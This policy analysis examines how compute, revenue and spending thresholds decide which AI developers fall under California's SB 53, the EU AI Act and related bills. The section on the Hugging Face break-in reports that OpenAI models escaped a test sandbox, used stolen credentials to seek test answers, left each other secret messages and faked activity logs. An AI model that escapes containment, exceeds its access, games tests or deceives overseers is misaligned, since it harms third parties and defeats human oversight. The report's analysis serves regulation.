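Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argued that training compute was an unreliable filter. Small models had repeatedly outperformed much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Better data, tools and more computation at the time of use could all improve a model with little or no extra training compute. Researchers also had a poor record of predicting the scale at which a particular ability would appear, so there was little scientific basis for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Hooker suggested that governments that used compute thresholds should adjust them as the field changed and combine them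 with other measures of risk.

The disagreement is partly about timing. Knowing a model's training compute in advance matters most to a regulator who wants precautions during training. It matters much less if the important precautions come at release, because by then developers can run capability tests, which measure the risk more directly. SB 53 requires most of its disclosures at release, though the safety framework it requires must also cover the internal use of models and the security of unreleased ones.

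When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in September 2024, he warned that focusing on the largest models could create "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which also picks out the largest models by compute but requires much less of their developers. The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

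### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on X that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with no more than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", as quoted by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The figure covers reinforcement learning and other later training, and many of the models used considerably less. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

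The same commenter guessed that training Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, had used more than 10^26 operations, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had probably used less. If that is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer in California, but it has to publish facts and risk assessments for only some of its models and can choose whether to do so for the others.

This is a much bigger problem for California's threshold of 10^26 than for the EU's threshold of 10^25, and Hooker's objection has held up well against California's choice. The EU's threshold may still cover all of these models, since "considerably less" than 10^26 can be several times more than 10^25, but it won't do so indefinitely. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of its previous level each year, a developer who needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP today could match the result with less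 than 10^25 in about 18 months.

More models are crossing both lines. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models from 12 developers that had probably passed 10^25. Nagrath's 2026 count also has 12 developers, so it may be out of date. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26. These 90% intervals depend on developers continuing to scale up compute much as before. If other companies are getting their gains from algorithms, as Anthropic is, the forecast for 10^26 is probably too high.

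Over time, a fixed compute threshold can therefore cover more models that are no longer remarkable while missing more that are. Raising the threshold would exclude some of the unremarkable models, but it would also miss even more of the remarkable ones.

Kumar and Manning also examined a line that moves with the frontier. If set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, few enough for a review team that could handle 27 safety cases a year. But a developer couldn't be sure in advance whether its model would be covered, because a competitor might finish a much larger run first. A moving line would also miss a very efficient model, as a fixed line does.

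Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A better algorithm lowers the loss even when compute stays the same, so loss reflects some of the progress that a compute threshold misses. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A developer can forecast loss before training but can only measure it afterwards, and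 two companies' figures are comparable only if they test on the same text.

McCandlish's disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements, some of which rely on monitoring the large computing clusters that frontier training needs. backslashN worried that trailing developers could soon train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. Whether that has already happened depends on how quickly other developers have learned the same techniques.

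### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only connection to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained wider permissions and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access.

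The models then reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and they got into its systems partly with stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. OpenAI said the models responsible included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released.

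An independent investigation by METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI disclosed all this voluntarily. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Accounts differ on why.

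KQED blames the definition of a reportable incident. SB 53 lists four kinds, and three of them require actual harm. Unauthorised access to a model's parameters and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law's examples of catastrophe involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Nothing like that happened at Hugging Face. According to the Assembly's analysis, late changes to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

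The remaining category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that reading goes further than the text. The exception applies only to this category, where the behaviour is deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. Faked logs look a lot like deception of the developer, so there is a reasonable argument that OpenAI had to report the incident if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

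Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether the incident met the threshold, although Snow had said plainly that it did not.

Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local takes this to mean the threat level that requires an incident report, but the remark could also refer to the 10^26 FLOP line for training compute. If so, it is doubtful, because Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

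SB 53 requires developers to report incidents that involve their frontier models, but only encourages them to report incidents that involve other models. If OpenAI had trained all the models involved with less than 10^26 FLOP, it would not have had to report the incident, even if someone had died.

The definition of harm is the better-supported explanation. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the purpose of SB 53 is not to collect reports of all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies, which is a reason based on the type of incident and not the size of the model. The compute explanation would need evidence that the models were below the line. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. SB 1047 also had a 10^26 line, so his claim makes sense only if the models were above it.

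Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable in the EU, though future ones may not be. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

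### Who can move the line

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a set period, normally three months. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. Designating individual models partly makes up for the crudeness of the threshold, but only if the Commission finds out about them, and a developer that trains efficiently enough to stay below 10^25 has no duty to notify it.

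In California, the legislature must pass a bill to change the compute threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes. At the signing, the Governor of California (2025) presented this review as a way to keep the law responsive. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but the bill no longer included that power when the California State Assembly (2025) analyzed it in September 2025.

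The department must also favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. Compute meets all three criteria better than capability tests do. The review is therefore more likely to change the compute threshold than to replace it with a different kind of rule.

In November 2026 California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that Governor Newsom had ordered. Its main recommendations, which appear in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), are that the state set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies". Taken literally, that would remove the compute threshold for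 basic duties and cover even a company that makes spam filters. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, according to a summary by Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. It would also expand incident reporting to cover loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer, and cut the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours. These changes would address both explanations for the Hugging Face gap. The bill's strongest duties, including hosting evaluators placed in the company by the state, would apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development.

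Without that second test, the lower line would subject a start-up that spent $14 million on one training run to the same duties as OpenAI. SB 27, a more aggressive bill introduced the same day, goes further in sparing smaller companies. It would limit the share of compute that a company can spend on frontier research, but only if the company has trained a model above 10^25 and spends more than $1 billion a year on such research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026).

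AB 1 would bring California into line with the EU but out of line with New York and Illinois, unless they follow. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns about the cost of such a patchwork, citing Michigan's House Bill 4668, which uses a spending threshold alone and no compute threshold. Differences in compute thresholds are a small nuisance by themselves, since a developer has to count its compute only once, but it is a bigger problem when the duties above and below those thresholds also differ.

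Congress may also override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. A bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would do so for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), but no member had formally introduced it when AB 1 appeared.

### The six systems under a compute rule

| System | EU AI Act | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
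|---|---|---|---|
| A: leading closed model, above 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Covered | Covered |
| B: equally capable, 5 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Covered |
| C: distilled open-weight model, 3 × 10^23 | General-purpose duties only | Not covered | Not covered |
| D: protein-design model, 2 × 10^24 | Below the systemic-risk line, and too specialised for the lower one | Not covered | Not covered |
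| E: CV-screening tool | Not covered by a compute line | Not covered | Not covered |
| F: spam filter | Not covered by a compute line | Not covered | Not covered |

SB 53 fails most clearly on B. B can do the same harm as A, and a safety case for it would prevent as much harm, yet the law requires nothing of the developer for B because B was trained more efficiently. Given McCandlish's disclosure, B can represent a good part of a leading company's models.

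C stays below the threshold because its count leaves out almost all the compute that went into A. The EU would add the compute A used to write C's training examples. If A has 500 billion active parameters and wrote 100 billion tokens, this adds 10^23 FLOP, which brings C to only 4 × 10^23. The EU would still require C's developer to provide a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but neither has much to do with whether C can help someone make a pathogen.

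President Biden's revoked executive order would have covered D, because it set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and D used 20 times that much. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 has a similar threshold. A lower threshold for one type of data is an easy way to include specialised models, but the regulator has to know in advance which types of data are dangerous.

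The main attraction of a compute rule is that it exempts F without burdening anyone. It also exempts E, and changing the threshold would not fix that, because a threshold low enough to cover E would also cover F and most other software that learns from data.

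## Drawing the line by the size of the developer

A compute rule can miss a dangerous model even when one of the world's largest AI companies trained it. An entity-based rule avoids this by giving companies above a certain size duties for all their frontier AI work, including models below any compute threshold. Lawmakers have measured size by yearly revenue, spending on compute and spending on AI research. Some agreements list the companies that signed instead of measuring size.

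### Two levels of duty in three states

Under SB 53, a compute threshold determines whether a developer has any obligations, and revenue determines how extensive they are. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Revenue from any business counts, so a supermarket chain's AI laboratory could be large because of the chain's grocery sales.

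A frontier developer below the revenue line has to publish only seven basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and the languages it supports, and none of them concerns whether the model is dangerous. Only large developers must provide the safety framework and the risk summaries, and give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. The law's fines also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report a serious incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it. Its employees can still sue if the company punishes them for reporting a danger.

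The revenue threshold was originally $100 million. According to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), raising it to $500 million was one of several changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

New York's original bill, which the legislature passed in 2025, instead applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the bill used this test because most AI developers didn't yet have significant revenue. According to JD Supra, the bill also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The amendments Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 dropped both provisions and adopted California's definitions almost word for word. The original bill would have fully covered a well-funded developer with no sales, but the amended law gives it only the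 lighter duties.

New York's rules still differ from California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Large developers in New York must also register with the Department of Financial Services, renew every two years and share the cost of the office that supervises them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department will publish a list of registered developers, so outsiders can check whether a company has registered.

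Illinois also puts its heaviest duties, the safety framework and the yearly audit, on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all of them. This makes compliance cheaper, but a developer below the revenue line in one state is below it in all three.

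### The case for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that whether regulation applies should depend mainly on the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The clause has no compute test, and they offered the $1 billion figure only as an illustration.

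Supporters of drawing the line by developer size argue mainly that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves and can't be traced to a single model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might hire someone who sabotages its internal safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. A rule about models would not address any of these problems.

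Models that might look acceptable alone can also be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a very capable AI agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Hundreds of small models working in parallel raise the same problem. In the Hugging Face break-in, where hundreds of agents worked together, each model's training compute would not have mattered under a company-based rule, but OpenAI's duty to report would still have depended on how the law defined an incident.

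Regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug that has left the factory doesn't normally become more dangerous through anything its maker does later, but they supervise the bank itself, because its safe products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that an AI developer is more like a bank, because it keeps running and changing its models while attackers look for new ways in. This is convincing for a model that the company runs on its own servers, but an open-weight model is more like a drug, since the developer can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies.

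A company-based rule is also easier to administer. Regulators don't have to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one, because the developer can report regularly on any major new capability it has found. Legislators can keep track of the five to ten American companies at the frontier more easily than they can keep track of those companies' models. Splitting a training run in two doesn't help a company avoid the rule, since both halves count towards the year's spending.

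Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be, and their examples range from public disclosure to oversight like that of nuclear plants. A safety case for an entire company would be hard to write, because a safety case concerns a stated use in a stated setting and the company's research changes all the time. A more practical rule would select companies by size and require a safety case for each of their important systems, including those that only their own staff use.

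### SB 27 and the billion-dollar line

SB 27, the Californian bill that would cap the share of compute spent on frontier research, combines a version of this idea with a compute test. It would apply to any "very large frontier developer", defined as one that has trained a model using more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, counting both compute and staff pay. The bill would also make these companies wait before using a new model to automate such research. Both limits would start on 1 April 2027.

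Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, see several ways companies could avoid it. Only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion threshold, so a company that spends $1.5 billion a year could escape by moving $600 million of its research to smaller models, leaving $900 million that counts. The limits also apply only to models above 10^25 FLOP, so Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

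They also worry about outsourcing. A start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without any delay, and the results could then reach the large developer. Rules on corporate affiliates wouldn't prevent this if the start-up were independent.

Any spending test also needs rules on what to count. If safety testing counts as research, a company that has spent $990 million has a reason to cancel $20 million of tests to stay under a $1 billion threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for such rules, intended to make thresholds harder to game and avoid discouraging companies from reducing risk.

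### Who escapes a size test

A capable small laboratory is the most serious omission. At the chip prices assumed earlier, system B's 5 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $70 million. Even if salaries, experiments and failed runs cost another $280 million, the laboratory would have spent only $350 million. SB 27 and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would not cover it, and SB 53 would not cover it because B's compute is too low. AB 1 would cover it, because its threshold is $100 million in research spending.

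This gap could grow. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $110 million in two years. Whether that matters depends on the risk. Some dangers may arise only in the most advanced systems, and a size test can continue to cover those if the leading companies remain the biggest spenders. But a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen doesn't become safer when the largest companies build better ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this objection and say they have no very good answer to it. They argue that a world with many such models would need much more investment in protecting critical infrastructure and would still need special rules for the companies at the frontier.

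For foreign developers of open-weight models, enforcement is a bigger problem than definition. Neither California's nor New York's definition of a frontier developer mentions nationality, so a foreign company with a large enough model and enough revenue could qualify. But collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the United States would be difficult. An American cloud company that only hosts the foreign model is not a frontier developer in New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so the state can't fine the host instead.

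A revenue test lags behind a developer's growth. A laboratory that earns $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 counts as large only from January 2028, and until then it can release frontier models without publishing any assessment of their catastrophic risks. A laboratory could also stay below the line through its contracts. Suppose a cloud company sells $2 billion of access to a laboratory's model and pays the laboratory a licence fee of $450 million. If neither company controls the other, the laboratory has only $450 million in revenue, and the cloud company does not count as a developer.

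Affiliate rules address the simpler form of evasion, splitting one company into several. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have tests for companies under common control, and they expect attempts at evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. Large investors are harder to classify. SB 53 doesn't define control, so it is unclear whether a technology company that owns 30% of a laboratory and supplies all its chips is an affiliate. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) may cover more joint projects, because its definition of a developer includes a "group of persons acting in concert".

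### AND or OR

A rule that requires both a large model and a large company always covers fewer cases than one that requires either. The table applies both rules to the six example systems, using SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million. The revenues are invented, and A and B each appear twice because the result depends on who made them.

| System and developer | Revenue | Compute AND revenue | Compute OR revenue |
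|---|---|---|---|
| A, from an established company | $10 billion | Covered | Covered |
| A, from a new laboratory | $50 million | Not covered | Covered |
| B, from an established company | $10 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| B, from a new laboratory | $50 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| C, from a start-up | $2 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| D, from a drug company | $30 billion | Not covered | Covered |
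| E, from a business software company | $4 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| F, from an email provider | $50 billion | Not covered | Covered |

The AND rule, which SB 53 uses for its heavier duties, is too narrow. It exempts the new laboratory's version of A, which is just as dangerous as the established company's. The OR rule is too broad because it covers a spam filter if its maker is rich, yet it still misses a frontier model from a small laboratory.

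Replacing revenue with spending on frontier research would improve the OR rule. The rule would no longer cover the makers of E and F, unless they also did frontier research, but it would still cover the established company's version of B. It would probably stop covering D's maker too, which could be a mistake if D can help someone design a toxin.

Lawmakers add a size test to a compute threshold mainly to protect small companies, but that reason is weak above 10^26 FLOP. Training such a model costs about $140 million in compute alone at the prices assumed earlier. The Future Society estimates that complying with a strict version of the EU's rules would cost €1.4 million, or about 1% of that. Even a $10 million safety case would add only about 7%, so a laboratory that can afford to train such a model can also afford to assess its risks. The case for a size test is much stronger at 10^25 FLOP,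 where one training run costs about $14 million.

### Do size tests favour large companies?

Critics of frontier AI laws often suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. They suspect the largest companies of wanting rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Some of the record fits this suspicion. OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023 (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*, 2026), and Anthropic supported SB 53. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group.

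Mowshowitz replies that AB 1 and SB 27 meaningfully restrict only frontier laboratories, so they would disadvantage OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is a good reply for any rule with a high size threshold, because a company that wanted to burden start-ups would ask for a low threshold or none. Under SB 53, a smaller frontier developer has to publish little more than seven facts.

California offers stronger evidence for the opposite charge, that large companies get rules too weak to constrain them. To address opponents' concerns, the legislature removed independent audits from SB 53, cut the maximum fine by 90% and raised the revenue threshold. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where modest bills that mirror industry practice have become law and the strictest have failed.

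None of this proves capture, since legislators with little technical expertise may sensibly start from what companies already do, and making a voluntary practice compulsory stops companies from dropping it when it becomes inconvenient. The risk of capture would be greater with a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under government supervision. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering one for AI, and its rules would bind every frontier developer. If the largest members dominated it, they could write the rules for their smaller competitors as well as for themselves. Lawfare argues that designing the body's governance carefully can limit this risk.

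### Federal proposals and the gap below them

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, uses both compute and company size to decide which rules apply. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and places more duties on larger developers. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed independent verifiers. The Department of Commerce could change the thresholds by rule, which is faster than passing a new law.

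The bill grew out of the same project as the Great American AI Act, the draft that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. If the override applied regardless of the developer's size while federal duties began at 10^26 FLOP, it would block AB 1, which would otherwise cover system B, and federal law would require nothing in its place. State rules on hiring software would probably survive, because they regulate how employers use AI.

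Congress could avoid the gap by overriding state law only for the developers and models that federal duties cover. The Department of Commerce could narrow the gap by lowering the compute threshold. The gap would be much wider if state laws were invalidated before Congress passed a law. A December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

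Other federal arrangements cover particular companies by agreement. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 likewise applies only to companies that accept it. Such agreements avoid arguments about thresholds, but a new laboratory has no obligations under them until it joins. A voluntary accord also can't override state law, so states remain free to cover everyone else.

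The least predictable arrangement is one with no published line. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Developers can't plan for criteria they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell which dangerous models the criteria miss.

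## What smaller, specialised and derived models can do

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that the state may one day need another law for models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier. The findings give no criteria for deciding when that law is needed. The evidence from 2026 suggests that it will be needed soon for hacking. Training compute was never a good guide to risk in biology.

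Even a frontier model doesn't always need a huge training run. Among their examples of frontier models in March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues named Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, the figure it published for the underlying model family, the usual formula gives

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) = 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

before any reinforcement learning. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a twenty-ninth of California's.

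### How fast the compute requirement falls

Better algorithms and better training data let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that first took C FLOP will take only L FLOP after

t = log(C / L) / log(g) years

Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold. If the training compute needed for it falls by a factor of three each year, a developer can reach the same ability with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, after log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1 years.

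The true rate is probably higher. Anson Ho guessed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that the requirement falls about tenfold a year when all stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
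| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 14 months |

The developer of system B needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP today. At Ho's central rate, it could match the result with less than 10^25 FLOP in about eight months; at a threefold yearly rate, this would take 18 months. AB 1 would lower California's threshold by a factor of ten, offsetting one year of progress at Ho's central rate. The yearly review of definitions under SB 53 would have to recommend a cut of that size every time to keep covering the same abilities.

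A threshold that rises with the frontier would stop covering these models even sooner. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute would therefore rise fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year. About seven months after an ability first appeared in the largest run, a model with that ability could be trained using less compute than the threshold.

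Other estimates vary widely around Ho's. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. Its headline figure depends on the weights its author chose for each level, and taking the median instead gives about 16-fold a year. McCandlish's disclosure about Claude, which 自由時報 reported, fits a high rate better than a low one, but it comes from a single company.

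Ho distrusts all these figures, including his own. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so each estimate depends on a few models. Many developers also tune their models to do well on the benchmarks that researchers use to measure ability. One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, and a critic calculated that this assumption alone could have made the estimated rate up to nine times too high.

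Small developers may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The paper extrapolates from experiments of this size to 10^23 FLOP, a scale so much larger that the trend may not hold.

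Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found slow progress in a larger but still small-scale experiment. They trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, using each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But Patel and Han tested only the first stage of training, and Ho's higher guess includes the later stages.

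These results are reassuring about a university laboratory that trains at a millionth of frontier scale, but much less so about a well-funded start-up that trains at 10^25 FLOP, which is only a factor of ten below California's threshold and gets most of the benefits of scale. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), the trend would eventually force governments to keep lowering their thresholds, and regulation by compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

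### Wider access and a moving frontier

Falling costs help the largest developers too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where each developer gets more performance from the same budget. A large developer therefore tends to discover a new ability first, and by the time smaller ones reach it, the large developer has advanced further.

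The delay depends on how much each developer can spend. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has also been rising by 49% a year. Combined with a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of reaching a given ability about 15-fold a year. If a leading company spends $140 million on the run that first produces an ability, a start-up with $14 million could reproduce it after about 10 months, and a hobbyist with $14,000 after about 3.4 years. With only a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, these delays become about 18 months and six years.

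A 10-month head start is short but useful for the start-up. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of large developers can deal with the most severe risks "at least for a time", if those risks come from the most capable models. This supports the narrow scope Wasil and colleagues proposed for affirmative safety, but only until the ability spreads.

The leaders' advantage also matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little, and anyone can catch up. Some dangers may also have a ceiling, reached once a model can give a novice all the help a particular attack requires.

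### How far behind open-weight models are

Most people who want a powerful model will download one, because that costs far less than training one. The lag between the best closed and the best open-weight models is therefore a more direct measure of how quickly dangerous abilities spread.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows each day until a better open model comes out, and Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

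The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that it matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks, but only a model from almost seven months earlier on longer attacks against simulated company networks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

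By December both sides had improved, but the gap was about the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, five months before Kimi's weights became public. Neither model completed the hardest network.

Open-weight models may look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers can train for public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. These comparisons leave out models that companies use only internally, so the lag behind the frontier is longer by an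 unknown amount.

Few of these qualifications help a regulator much. Even with a ten-month lag, a model that warrants a safety case today will have a downloadable equivalent within a year. Such equivalents are also getting cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though the cheapest model made less progress.

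### Distilled models

Distillation shortens the delay further, because a model trained on a stronger model's answers doesn't have to learn everything from raw text. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the original model's measured ability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

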